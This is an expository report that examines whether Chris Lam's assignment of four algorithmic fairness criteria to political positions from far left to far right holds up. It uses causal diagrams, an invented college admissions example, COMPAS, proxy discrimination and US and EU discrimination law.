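# Mapping Algorithmic Fairness Definitions onto Left and Right: Whether the Fit Holds and What It Hides

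## Fairness criteria, causal diagrams and the terms left and right

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms that help make decisions about people do so fairly. A bank may use such an algorithm to choose borrowers, and some US courts use one when they set bail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the term has no special moral meaning. It covers arguments about ordinary fairness in a new setting, so people's general disagreements about what fairness requires arise here too.

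Computer scientists have tried to make the disagreement precise by writing fairness criteria, which are exact conditions, usually mathematical, that a way of making decisions either meets or fails. For example, "The college must admit men and women at the same rate" is a fairness criterion, but "The college must be fair to women" is too vague to be one.

Much of the field grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a high-risk score. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so by that measure the tool treated the two groups alike. Researchers soon proved that a tool can almost never treat two groups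 alike by both measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody therefore has to choose between the criteria on grounds other than mathematics.

Chris Lam's *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes a link between fairness criteria and political ideology, assigning four criteria to four positions from the far left to the far right. Testing this assignment, which this report calls "the mapping", requires a little notation.

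### Five letters

Lam describes a decision with five variables. College admissions, one of Lam's own examples, shows what each stands for.

| Letter | Name | In college admissions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protected attribute | The applicant's race or sex |
| W | Merit | How well qualified the applicant really is |
| X | Data | Grades and test scores |
| D | Decision | Whether the college admits the applicant |
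| Y | Outcome | Whether the applicant goes on to graduate |

A protected attribute is a group membership that discrimination law restricts as a basis for decisions. Merit is the quality the decision ought to reward. In lending, merit would be creditworthiness and Y would be repayment of the loan. Lam calls W the mediator because it stands between the group and the data.

The difference between W and X matters more than any other in the table. Grades and test scores sit in a file where anyone can read them. Merit does not, and Lam treats it as something that nobody observes directly. A student who learned a great deal at a school with no advanced courses may be better qualified than the transcript suggests, and a student with an expensive tutor may be worse qualified. Two people can agree on every entry in an applicant's file and still disagree about the applicant's merit. (The letter is not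 standard. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use W for a selection of the recorded facts, which a college can look up.)

Graduation is an awkward measure of who deserved a place because the admission decision can itself affect whether an applicant graduates. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, a rejected applicant may attend another university and graduate there. For each applicant, the college sees only what happened after the decision it made, not what would have happened after the opposite one.

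### How to read a causal diagram

A causal diagram uses arrows between variables to show what its author assumes affects what. Those assumptions can be false even if the diagram is drawn correctly. *Causal Models*, a chapter of the textbook Integrated Inferences, treats such models as formal statements of belief about how the world works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the arrows with a gas grill. Turning the knob changes the gas level, the gas level changes the flame, and the flame cooks the meat:

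knob → gas level → flame → meat

An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second even while everything else in the diagram stays fixed. A missing arrow rules out such a direct effect. No arrow runs from the knob straight to the meat, so the knob affects the meat only through the gas and the flame. If somebody lights a kerosene fire in the grill and holds the flame at a fixed height, turning the knob no longer affects the meat.

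Lam's basic diagram for a decision has the same shape:

A → W → X → D

The first arrow means that group membership affects merit, for instance because the groups went to different schools. The second means that merit affects grades and test scores, and the third means that the college bases its decision on those records. Lam adds two arrows into the outcome, W → Y and D → Y, because graduation depends on both the student's merit and whether the college admitted the student.

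The diagram can also include an arrow A → D, which means that the college takes the applicant's group itself into account, for or against the applicant. Much of the political argument concerns this arrow. The influence along it is the direct effect of A on D, the influence through merit and data is the indirect effect, and the total effect is the sum of the two. The arrow alone does not show how large the direct effect is, or whether the college favors a group or holds its members back. Lam has to add plus and minus signs to show the direction.

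The basic chain makes the strong assumption that group membership can affect the test score only through merit. Corbett-Davies and colleagues instead use a diagram of admissions in which race affects educational opportunity, which separately affects students' preparation and their admissions test scores. The second route includes test coaching, which can raise a score without making a student readier for college. An admissions committee could accept the influence of race through preparation but object to its influence through coaching. It could not express that objection with the basic chain, which has no route from group to score that bypasses merit.

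Diagrams of this kind have two further limits. Their arrows may not form a loop, so they cannot show a decision this year changing a group's merit ten years later. They also treat race or sex as a cause, which is harder to make sense of than a cause that can be adjusted directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that anyone who speaks of the effect of race must specify what "changing an individual's race" would mean. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what the decision-maker perceives, for example by putting a different name on the same job application. This works for the arrow A → D but helps much less with A → W, where the supposed cause is a whole upbringing.

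### Independence, with and without conditions

Fairness criteria mostly take the form of statements about independence. Two variables are independent when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. "The decision is independent of the protected attribute" has the notation

D ⊥ A

and it means that learning an applicant's group would not change your estimate of the applicant's chance of admission.

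Conditional independence is the same idea applied among people who are alike in some further respect. In the grill, the position of the knob tells you a good deal about how the meat will turn out. Once you know the height of the flame, though, the knob tells you nothing more. Philosophers say that the flame "screens off" the knob from the meat. The corresponding statement for admissions is

D ⊥ A | W

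where the upright bar means "given". Among applicants of equal merit, knowing the group tells you nothing about the decision. The chain A → W → X → D has this property as long as it lacks the extra arrow A → D, for the same reason that the grill does.

Neither statement implies the other. A college could admit two groups at equal rates while treating equally qualified members of the two groups differently. It could also treat equally qualified applicants identically but admit the groups at unequal rates because a larger share of one group was qualified. A third, stricter statement, D ⊥ (A, W), means that knowing both group and merit does not help predict the decision.

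Because independence concerns frequencies rather than causes, a decision can be independent of group membership even when an arrow runs from A to D. Suppose that belonging to a certain group lowers an applicant's chances through the data and that the college raises them by exactly the same amount through the arrow A → D. The group then affects the decision along two routes, but the effects cancel, so D ⊥ A holds.

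Lam's four criteria use only A, W and D. They leave out the outcome, Y, but both sides in the COMPAS dispute used criteria that depend on what defendants went on to do. Those criteria, which did the most to start the field, therefore can't be placed on Lam's political scale.

### Individual fairness and equal selection rates

Two definitions come up again and again in arguments over the mapping. The first is individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a mathematical form, with university admission among their examples. They begin with a measure of distance between any two applicants x and y, written d(x, y), which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who are completely different. The college's rule gives each applicant some probability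 p of admission. For a yes-or-no decision the requirement is then

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The gap between two people's chances may not exceed the distance between the people. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent. If they are 0 apart, their chances must be equal. A college with one place left and two indistinguishable candidates can satisfy the rule by tossing a coin, but not by picking the candidate whose essay is on top of the pile.

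What the definition requires depends on the measure of distance, which it does not supply. Dwork and colleagues describe justifying the measure as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. In education the usual choice is academic preparation. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) describes an algorithm as individually fair if it classifies similarly prepared students similarly. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives merit as the common answer among philosophers, but adds that nothing in the principle requires it. An employer who wants cheap labor could count all applicants who would accept the same low wage as similar, while someone else might count people as similar when they need the job equally. The measure can also take account of group membership. Dwork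 and colleagues mention that some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. After that adjustment, two applicants with different raw scores can count as similar.

Lam takes "similar" to mean similarly qualified, which makes individual fairness close, but not identical, to D ⊥ A | W. A college that chose among qualified applicants by eye color could satisfy the independence statement if eye color were unrelated to group, but it would still treat similar applicants differently.

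The second definition is equal selection rates, which means that each group receives the favorable decision at the same rate. With two groups and D = 1 for admission, the formula is

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 2)

This is D ⊥ A for a yes-or-no decision. It is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. "Group fairness" usually means the same thing, as it does in Lam's paper, but it can be broader. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, also count criteria that compare error rates between groups as group-level notions.

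Equal selection rates are easy to check because they need no measure of merit, but this also leaves them open to abuse. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks the wrong members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point about the group. Its selection rates could still be equal. They also prove that individual fairness guarantees nearly equal selection rates between two groups only when the groups lie close together on the chosen measure of distance. The further apart the groups are, the more likely a college will have to give up either individual fairness or equal selection rates.

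### Two hundred applicants

A small invented case lets us compare criteria by counting. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Each applicant is either qualified or not.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Group 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Both groups | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The college fills every place, so it admits half of all applicants under any rule. It has exactly as many places as qualified applicants, so it never has to reject a qualified person for lack of room. Merit and group are not independent in this pool, since an applicant from group 1 has a 60 percent chance of being qualified and an applicant from group 2 has a 40 percent chance.

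The table stipulates who is qualified, although real merit comes in degrees and can't be observed directly. The simplest starting assumption is that grades and test scores identify the qualified applicants correctly. The table does not show what caused the gap between 60 and 40. Worse schools for group 2, different choices by the applicants and their families, or some mixture could all produce the same numbers.

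### What left and right refer to

According to Lam, people on the left (liberals and progressives) tend to explain such a gap by circumstances and institutions, while people on the right (conservatives and libertarians) tend to explain it by the choices and traits of the people concerned.

The labels "left" and "right" each combine economic, cultural and legal views. The economic question is whether inequality is a fault of capitalism or a useful incentive. The cultural question is how far history or a group's own habits account for its position today. The legal question is whether the law should mainly stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of their group, or should also restrict neutral rules that burden one group more than another. Lam's paper presents these views as going together. They often do, but a person can want higher taxes and oppose racial preferences in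 admissions, or the reverse, and a single left-right scale has no obvious place for that person.

The mapping is also mostly about how Americans argue over race. Lam gives the European Union's legal terms alongside the American ones, but the history in the paper is of slavery, Jim Crow segregation and redlining (the refusal of loans to people in certain neighborhoods), and the main policy in dispute is race-based affirmative action. Parties of the left and right may line up differently in a country where the groups at issue are castes or linguistic minorities.

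## How the four criteria are assigned to four political positions

Lam runs Epistamai, a start-up that develops AI for high-stakes decisions in highly regulated industries. He previously studied algorithmic bias in credit decisions as a data scientist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. A bank that lends by algorithm must avoid illegal discrimination, so its engineers and lawyers need to agree on what that means.

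Lam thinks they have lacked the means to agree. Researchers had tried to turn the legal definitions of discrimination into formulas, mostly by measuring correlations. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan identified nearly two dozen fairness metrics, and none fully matched the law. Other researchers used causal diagrams, which Lam prefers, but he thinks they took too little account of politics. People disagree about where bias enters the data, and a single diagram can't represent all their views.

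Lam's remedy is to draw a separate diagram for each set of beliefs. Policymakers of either party could then see what their own view of inequality implies for an algorithm and write rules accordingly. Businesses and regulators could use the same diagrams to discuss whether a model breaks the law, in causal language that both data scientists and lawyers can follow. Lam does not say at this stage whose beliefs are correct, but his conclusions in a later case study of racial inequality in the United States are much closer to the right's.

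### From free will to a political side

The argument starts from the assumption that people have free will. If they do, they make their own decisions, and others may hold them responsible for the results. Most decisions affect only the person who makes them, but powerful people also make decisions for others, such as who gets a loan, and they are responsible for those too. Lam adds that people readily accept praise for good results but resist blame for bad ones.

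But nobody's choices are completely free. Sociologists contrast agency, a person's ability to act independently, with social structure, meaning the laws, institutions and norms that limit people's choices. Poorer people run into those limits more often than richer people. So when somebody ends up badly off, an observer can blame the person, the circumstances or both.

Attribution theory, which Fritz Heider proposed in 1958, describes how people make that judgment. An internal attribution explains an outcome by a person's behavior or traits, and an external attribution explains it by the situation. Lam gives the example of a student who does poorly on an exam. The student may have been lazy and should have studied more, or the exam may have been too hard, or the professor may have taught the material badly. Lam considers the exam unbiased and fair if the student is to blame, but biased and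 unfair if the professor is.

The rest of the argument depends on this step because it turns a judgment about blame into a judgment about bias. Lam accepts that the judgment is much harder in practice, since internal and external causes can reinforce each other. For instance, a student who has a bad teacher may give up studying, in which case both explanations are partly true.

The same reasoning applies to groups. In the invented college, group 1 has more qualified applicants than group 2. People who attribute this gap to internal causes will regard grades and test scores as a sound basis for admission, while those who attribute it to worse schools or past exclusion will regard them as biased.

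"Biased" has an unusual meaning here. In the diagram for the external view, the bias enters at the arrow A → W, before anyone sits the test. Lam would color the scores as biased even if they reported every applicant's preparation perfectly, because unfair treatment produced the difference in preparation.

From there it is a short step to a rule. If the data are sound, the college should use them and ignore the applicant's group. If the data are biased, a college that relies on them repeats the original unfairness, so it should do something to offset the bias. The whole chain runs:

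who or what is to blame → whether the data are biased → which rule is fair → left or right

The last link depends on the left tending to make external attributions and the right tending to make internal ones. Lam argues that external attributions morally justify strong government interventions such as affirmative action. Internal attributions justify limited intervention, and he treats unawareness as the limited option. He is describing tendencies, so a conservative who blames bad schools for the gap is not a counterexample.

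In the first version of the paper, posted in December 2024, he also associated the left with the philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, and the right with the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Thomas Sowell. Of the four, only Sowell remained in the references of the 2025 conference version.

At its strongest, this is a rather generous account of political disagreement. It holds that left and right agree that bias connected with a person's group should not affect the decision, but disagree about whether the data already contain such bias. Each side's preferred rule is reasonable given what it believes, and neither side has to be acting in bad faith. The account also explains why the argument is so hard to settle, since even a perfect measure of merit would not show who was to blame for the gap.

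### Four kinds of fairness and four kinds of discrimination

Lam draws eight diagrams, four for kinds of fairness and four for kinds of discrimination. All use the same chain, from group to merit to data to decision to outcome. Black marks an unbiased variable, red marks bias against a disadvantaged group, and blue marks bias in its favor. The color spreads along the arrows, so if merit is red, the data, decision and outcome turn red too, unless something intervenes.

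Unawareness has the simplest diagram. Everything is black and no arrow runs from A to D, so the college cannot hold an applicant's group against them. If the person looking at the diagram thinks past exclusion explains group 2's lower scores, the arrows stay the same but everything from merit onward turns red. On this view, the college passes an old injustice on to new applicants by ignoring group membership. Lam calls this covert discrimination.

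Affirmative action adds the arrow A → D in blue to offset the red that arrives through the data, which makes the decision black. The outcome stays red because admission does little to make up for years of worse schooling. Someone who believes the data were sound sees nothing to offset, and so regards the added arrow as the bias and the policy as reverse discrimination. Lam illustrates the harm with a lender who approves a minority borrower who isn't creditworthy and who then defaults, so the person harmed is the one the policy favored. The more familiar complaint, that a better-qualified applicant loses the place, comes up only later in the paper.

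Supremacism starts from the belief that the data are biased the other way. An advantaged group may think that a disadvantaged group has had preferential treatment for years, so that its members' records now look better than they should. The data are blue, and a red arrow from A to D "corrects" them. Lam suggests that such a belief might explain an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which employers favored résumés with white-sounding names over the same résumés with Black-sounding names. To anyone who does not think the disadvantaged group's records are inflated, the red arrow is overt discrimination. Lam lists supremacism as a form of fairness because it looks fair to the people who want it, such as white supremacists, and he does not endorse it.

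With a lottery, the college again believes that the data are biased against the disadvantaged group, but it stops using them. It removes the arrow from X to D and either draws names or applies a fixed rule that admits everybody or nobody. Lam sees an advantage in giving every combination of race, sex and religion the same selection rate, since a college that corrects for race may still leave a gap between, say, men and women of one religion. Applicants also can't improve their chances by changing their data.

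The matching complaint is called "no" discrimination, a play on two senses of "discrimination." An algorithm that ignores the data cannot discriminate between the groups, but it also cannot tell a strong applicant from a weak one. Someone who trusts the data will therefore see this as favoring whichever group has the weaker records.

Lam also expresses the pairs as sums. He calls a decision fair if the direct and indirect effects of group membership add up to zero, and discriminatory if they do not. The table below combines two of his tables. A plus sign means the effect favors the disadvantaged group, and a minus sign means it harms the group.

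| Fairness / paired discrimination | Direct effect | Indirect effect, to supporters | Total, to supporters | Indirect effect, to critics | Total, to critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness / covert | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − |
| Affirmative action / reverse | + | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Supremacism / overt | − | + | 0 | 0 | − |
| Lottery / "no" | 0 | − and +, which cancel | 0 | + | + |

Supporters and critics of a rule agree about its direct effect, since anyone can check whether the rule uses the applicant's group. They disagree only about its indirect effect, and that is enough for one side to call the rule fair and the other to call it discriminatory. This is what Lam means when he pairs each kind of fairness with a kind of discrimination.

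The indirect effect in this table includes only what the observer regards as bias. If the invented college practices unawareness and its records are accurate, it admits 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2, but supporters of unawareness still enter a zero because they see nothing unfair in the gap. Lam calls these entries normative effects and reports the gaps themselves, fair or not, in a separate table.

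The signs also give the best available reason for arranging the positions along a line, although Lam does not state it. The left believes that the data are biased against the disadvantaged group, the right believes that they are unbiased, and the far right believes that they are biased in the group's favor. These beliefs put three of the four positions in order, but they do not separate the left from the far left, because supporters of affirmative action and supporters of lotteries agree about the data and differ only over the remedy.

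### The political table

Lam then assigns each kind of fairness to a political position:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of fairness | Lottery | Affirmative action | Unawareness | Supremacism |
| Criterion | D ⊥ (A, W) | D ⊥ A | D ⊥ A given W | D is not independent of A |
| Individual fairness | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group fairness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
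| Pearl's "law" | (blank) | First | Second | (blank) |

Lam gives reasons for the two middle columns. He argues that under unawareness, a college's decision is independent of race once merit is known, so the college treats similarly qualified applicants similarly. Under affirmative action, the college uses race to make up for what he calls deficiencies in an applicant's merit that result from systemic racism, and this brings the groups' selection rates closer together. For the extremes, he states without argument that a lottery satisfies both kinds of fairness and supremacism violates both.

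The last row refers to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the kind of causal diagram that Lam uses. Pearl has named two fundamental laws of causal inference. One concerns counterfactuals and interventions, or what would have happened if something had been different. The other, conditional independence, lets a researcher tell from a diagram which variables should be unrelated once others are known.

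Lam connects affirmative action with counterfactuals because the college imagines what it would have decided if the applicant had belonged to another group, and then intervenes to reach the same decision. He connects unawareness with conditional independence because D ⊥ A | W is a conditional independence statement. This row does little to support the political claim, because both laws belong to one theory and an analyst who works with causal diagrams needs both, whatever their politics.

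Lam extends the contrast beyond fairness criteria in a chart he calls a systems map. It pairs left with right in politics, structure with agency in sociology, external with internal attribution in psychology, socialism with capitalism in economics, and affirmative action with unawareness in machine learning. The 2025 version also pairs social with cultural in anthropology. The version on a poster for a 2024 conference instead pairs rationalism with empiricism in philosophy. Neither chart includes the lottery or supremacism, though Lam had already labeled them far left and far right on the poster. The reasoning about internal and external causes produces only two sides, so the extremes need some further argument.

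### The legal table

A second table links the four kinds of discrimination to the law:

| Type of discrimination | US term | EU term |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Reverse | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Covert | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
| "No" | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |

The sorting depends on whether group membership directly affects the decision (the arrow A → D). If it does, Lam says we "might consider" this disparate treatment, whichever group benefits. If group membership affects the decision only through merit and data, the rule is neutral on its face and the possible claim is disparate impact.

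Lam also translates the American test for disparate impact into his notation. The first step is to determine whether a neutral policy harms a protected group, which means comparing decisions D across groups A. If it does, the business must show that the policy is necessary, which for Lam means arguing that the data X have some causal relationship to merit W. The last step is to search for an alternative model that would discriminate less. A bank's compliance department may find this translation the most useful thing in the paper, because it links each legal question to a particular part of the diagram.

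It works only if the data measure what they appear to measure. Lenders have used zip codes as a stand-in for race, and a zip code doesn't measure creditworthiness the way a credit history does. Lam sets this problem aside by assuming that X always measures merit directly, and deals with proxies in a separate paper on credit.

According to Lam, the left concentrates on disparate impact and the right on disparate treatment. His table fits this for the two middle positions, where the left objects to unawareness as covert discrimination and the right objects to affirmative action as reverse discrimination. "No" discrimination fits less well. The people most likely to complain about a lottery are those who trust the data, whom Lam places on the right, yet their claim would be disparate impact. They would also struggle to meet the first step of the legal test, because a lottery leaves no gap in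 selection rates except by chance. On the 2024 poster, Lam had attached legal terms only to overt and covert discrimination, which are the easier cases.

### What the paper cites for each placement

Lam cites five books as evidence of a heated debate over group disparities: Heather Mac Donald's *When Race Trumps Merit*, Thomas Sowell's *Discrimination and Disparities*, Ibram X. Kendi's *Stamped from the Beginning*, Glenn Loury's *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* and Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract*. These are good evidence that prominent writers disagree about the causes of racial inequality, but they are not surveys of what liberals and conservatives believe. Lam gives no separate citation for his next claim, that the left is more likely to make external attributions.

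When he places unawareness on the right and affirmative action on the left, he cites four academic works on fairness and bias in machine learning, by Reuben Binns, by Alessandro Castelnovo and colleagues, by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, and by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin. He cites them for the claims that unawareness leads to individual fairness and that affirmative action leads to group fairness, so they support the yes-or-no entries in the table but not the political labels above them. In the American case study, he associates affirmative action particularly with Democrats and unawareness particularly with Republicans, again without citing a poll or a party platform.

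Lam cites no sources when he places the two extremes. The closest thing to evidence for supremacism is the résumé experiment he mentions earlier, but the experimenters recorded how employers responded to names, not how those employers voted or whether they thought Black applicants' records were inflated. He names no far-left party, movement or writer that has called for a lottery. Many American readers will accept the two middle placements from what they know of politics. They are much less likely to have heard of a far-left campaign to allocate mortgages at random, so the missing citation matters more for the lottery.

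Nobody appears to have published a response to the paper.

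## Unawareness and affirmative action: what the two criteria require

Lam pairs the mainstream right with the rule of unawareness and the formula D ⊥ A | W, and the mainstream left with the rule of affirmative action and the formula D ⊥ A. The mapping works only if each rule matches its formula. They match in the invented college as long as the test correctly identifies the qualified applicants.

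### The two rules applied to 200 applicants

Under unawareness, the college ignores group membership and admits everyone who passes the test, 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2. Equal selection rates require 50 from each group. To admit as many qualified students as possible while meeting that requirement, the college takes 50 of the 60 qualified applicants from group 1, and all 40 qualified applicants plus 10 unqualified ones from group 2.

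| | Unawareness | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group 1 | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Admitted from group 2 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Qualified applicants admitted, group 1 | 60 of 60 (100%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |
| Qualified applicants admitted, group 2 | 40 of 40 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Unqualified applicants admitted, group 1 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants admitted, group 2 | 0 of 60 | 10 of 60 (17%) |

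The top two rows test D ⊥ A, which holds only for equal selection rates, and the other four test D ⊥ A | W, which holds only for unawareness. Lam's table is right so far, and the dispute is only over ten places.

No cleverer policy would satisfy both formulas and still reward merit. Suppose the college treats equally qualified people alike, admitting a share q of the qualified applicants and a share u of the unqualified ones in both groups. The selection rates are then

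group 1: 0.6q + 0.4u

group 2: 0.4q + 0.6u

The difference is 0.2(q − u), which is zero only if the college gives unqualified applicants the same chance (u) as qualified ones (q).

D ⊥ A also does not specify which 50 people the college takes from each group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that equalizes admission rates for men and women by admitting only those women who faced few barriers. This satisfies D ⊥ A but does not help the women who faced the most barriers. Lam describes affirmative action as a way to make up for past disadvantage, and D ⊥ A does not express that aim.

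### A blind rule can treat equally qualified people unequally

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines unawareness as not explicitly using protected attributes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues distinguish fairness definitions that limit the influence of group membership on decisions from those that limit disparities in the results. Unawareness limits influence by restricting what goes into a decision, while D ⊥ A | W limits the gap in results between equally qualified members of different groups.

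A faulty test is enough to make the two criteria require different things. Suppose an applicant needs a true score of 70 to be qualified. The test reports group 1's scores correctly but scores everyone in group 2 ten points too low, perhaps because they take it in their second language. Ten qualified members of group 2 have true scores between 70 and 74, so the college sees scores between 60 and 64. Ten unqualified members of group 1 have scores between 65 and 69. When the college fills its 100 places in order of reported score, the ten from group 1 get in ahead of the ten from group 2.

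The college now admits all 60 qualified applicants from group 1 but only 30 of the 40 from group 2. Unawareness holds because the college never looked at anyone's group, but D ⊥ A | W fails because qualified applicants are admitted at a rate of 100 percent in group 1 and 75 percent in group 2.

The college could fix this by adding ten points to every score from group 2. It would then admit the same 100 qualified people as with an accurate test, and D ⊥ A | W would hold again. But the college would be using group membership in favor of the disadvantaged group. This policy doesn't fit anywhere in Lam's table. It satisfies the right's formula by a method that Lam reserves for the left, and it isn't affirmative action as Lam defines it, because the selection rates are still 60 and 40 percent.

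A similar problem can arise even when the test is not biased against anyone. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) considers lenders whose predictions are merely imprecise. Borrowers who would repay can be less likely to get a loan if they come from a group with lower average creditworthiness, even when the predictions ignore group membership. One reason is that creditworthy members of such a group tend to be closer to the cutoff, so a random error is more likely to push them below it. Someone who thinks that merit comes in degrees could answer that these borrowers were not equally qualified. The paper's preferred remedy is to collect better data, which a supporter of unawareness could also accept.

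*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) finds that when one group's data are noisier than the other's, an employer can't equalize the groups' error rates without taking group membership into account, and may not be able to even then. A program that ignores group membership and minimizes total errors will fit the majority if it can't fit both groups.

Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a COMPAS risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with data from Broward County, Florida. A judge who relied on the score would treat a woman more harshly than an equally risky man. The researchers add that some judges, at least anecdotally, already mentally discount women's scores.

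Ignoring group membership can, in principle, hurt everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) describes a bank that sees one fact about each borrower. The fact indicates reliability in one group and risk in the other. If the bank knows each borrower's group, it can use the fact to identify the better half of each group and lend to them profitably. If it must ignore the group, the two signals cancel, every borrower looks like an average risk, and with a suitable cutoff the bank lends to nobody. The example is constructed, and few real facts about borrowers would reverse their meaning so neatly.

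Supporters of unawareness can reasonably reply that the college can add the right number of points only if it knows how large the test's error is. Merit is unobserved, so people will argue about that number, and a college allowed to adjust scores by group could adjust them too far. An auditor can check whether an algorithm uses race by looking at its inputs, but nobody can check D ⊥ A | W so directly. A person might therefore support unawareness as a workable rule while admitting that it sometimes fails to achieve the goal. That position treats the rule and the goal as different things, and Lam's column for the right contains both.

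### Proxies and redlining

Lam links the two criteria by assuming that the data X measure only merit. If that is true, group membership A can affect the decision D under a blind rule only through merit W, which guarantees D ⊥ A | W. The faulty test violates this assumption because it adds a direct arrow from A to X.

Unawareness also fails when a proxy, such as a zip code, stands in for race. A lender that practices redlining can truthfully say it never asked about anyone's race. Dwork and colleagues point out that the protected group need not be a majority in the neighborhood, as long as its share is higher there than elsewhere.

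Proxies are hard to remove because many parts of the data can correlate with a person's group. Dwork and colleagues cite a study in which researchers predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook. Deleting the man's own stated preference would not have hidden it. An algorithm can use such proxies without anyone intending it to, and the people who run it may not know.

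Kusner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. The insurer can't observe aggressiveness, so it charges more for red cars. Because it ignores race, it overcharges careful drivers of that race who drive red cars.

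The insurer could ignore color, but it would lose some information about who drives aggressively. It could instead consider race as well as color. Once it knows how much of the preference for red cars is associated with race, it can subtract that part, and what remains reflects aggressive driving. Kusner and colleagues show that in a simple linear model, predicting accidents from race and color together amounts to predicting them from aggressiveness.

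This example should divide the people Lam places on the right. Those who think an insurer should never consider race will either accept the overcharging or give up the information about car color. But anyone who mainly wants equally careful drivers to pay the same price has a reason to let the insurer consider race.

Lam sets proxies aside, which is reasonable in a first model. But the match between unawareness and D ⊥ A | W then depends partly on an assumption of the diagram, and it doesn't hold for color-blind rules in general.

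### Equal rates and affirmative action also come apart

The formula D ⊥ A doesn't distinguish between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Suppose group 1 in the invented college is women and group 2 is men. Equal selection rates then require the college to turn away ten qualified women and admit ten unqualified men. Lam defines affirmative action as help for a disadvantaged group, so this policy counts as affirmative action only if men are the disadvantaged group. It would be odd to call the policy left-wing just because the two rates are equal.

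The rates can also be equal without any preference. If each group had 50 qualified applicants and the test were accurate, a blind rule would admit 50 from each. Unawareness would then satisfy both the left's formula and the right's.

Conversely, a college can practice affirmative action without equalizing the rates. Admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' SAT scores need not aim for any particular rate. Suppose the invented college adds enough points to move five places, so that it admits 55 people from group 1 and 45 from group 2. D ⊥ A fails because the two numbers differ. D ⊥ A | W also fails, because the college admits 92 percent of the qualified applicants in group 1 and all of those in group 2. Most people would call this affirmative action, yet it satisfies neither formula that Lam assigns to the mainstream positions.

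Lam's wording is looser than his formula. He writes that affirmative action gives groups "more similar" rates, which describes the college with 55 and 45 quite well, but independence requires identical rates.

American employment guidelines also use a looser standard, the four-fifths rule, which dates from 1978. An employer may face a claim of disparate impact if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021, *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*). This is a rule of thumb, though vendors of hiring software have treated it as a strict limit. If the rule applied to the invented college, unawareness would fail, since 40 is 67 percent of 60. Moving five places would be enough to pass, since 45 is 82 percent of 55.

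Exact equality also requires the direct and indirect effects of group membership to cancel, so a preference at the invented college has to close the whole 20-percentage-point gap. Researchers who draw causal diagrams from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that such cancellations don't happen. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, adopt this assumption to exclude cases where a group criterion holds by coincidence. At a college with a strict equal-rates policy, the cancellation is deliberate, so a researcher who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude from the equal rates that group membership had no influence.

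### Individual fairness depends on who counts as similar

Under individual fairness, Lam's table lists Yes for unawareness and No for affirmative action. The No is correct if "similar" means similar in accurately measured merit. For example, a college with equal selection rates turns away ten qualified members of group 1 while it admits ten unqualified members of group 2.

Supporters of affirmative action may reject that measure of similarity, however. One argument, described by Dwork and colleagues, is that the usual measure may miss potential that people never developed because they lacked resources. A college that accepts this argument should compare the strongest applicants in one group with the strongest in the other, even if their scores differ.

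Dwork and colleagues formalize the argument by looking for a new measure that stays close to the old one but brings the two groups together. They calculate how far apart two groups are using the Earthmover distance, which is the least effort needed to reshape one group into the other, as if moving piles of earth. In the invented college, a qualified and an unqualified applicant are 1 apart, and two equally qualified applicants are 0 apart. Group 1 is 60 percent qualified and group 2 is 40 percent qualified, so reshaping one into the other means moving 20 percent of the people a distance of 1, which gives an Earthmover distance of 0.2.

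That number is also the largest gap in selection rates that individual fairness permits. In this example it is 20 percentage points, the same gap that unawareness produced. If the college instead matches applicants by rank within their own group, the distance falls to zero and individual fairness requires equal selection rates.

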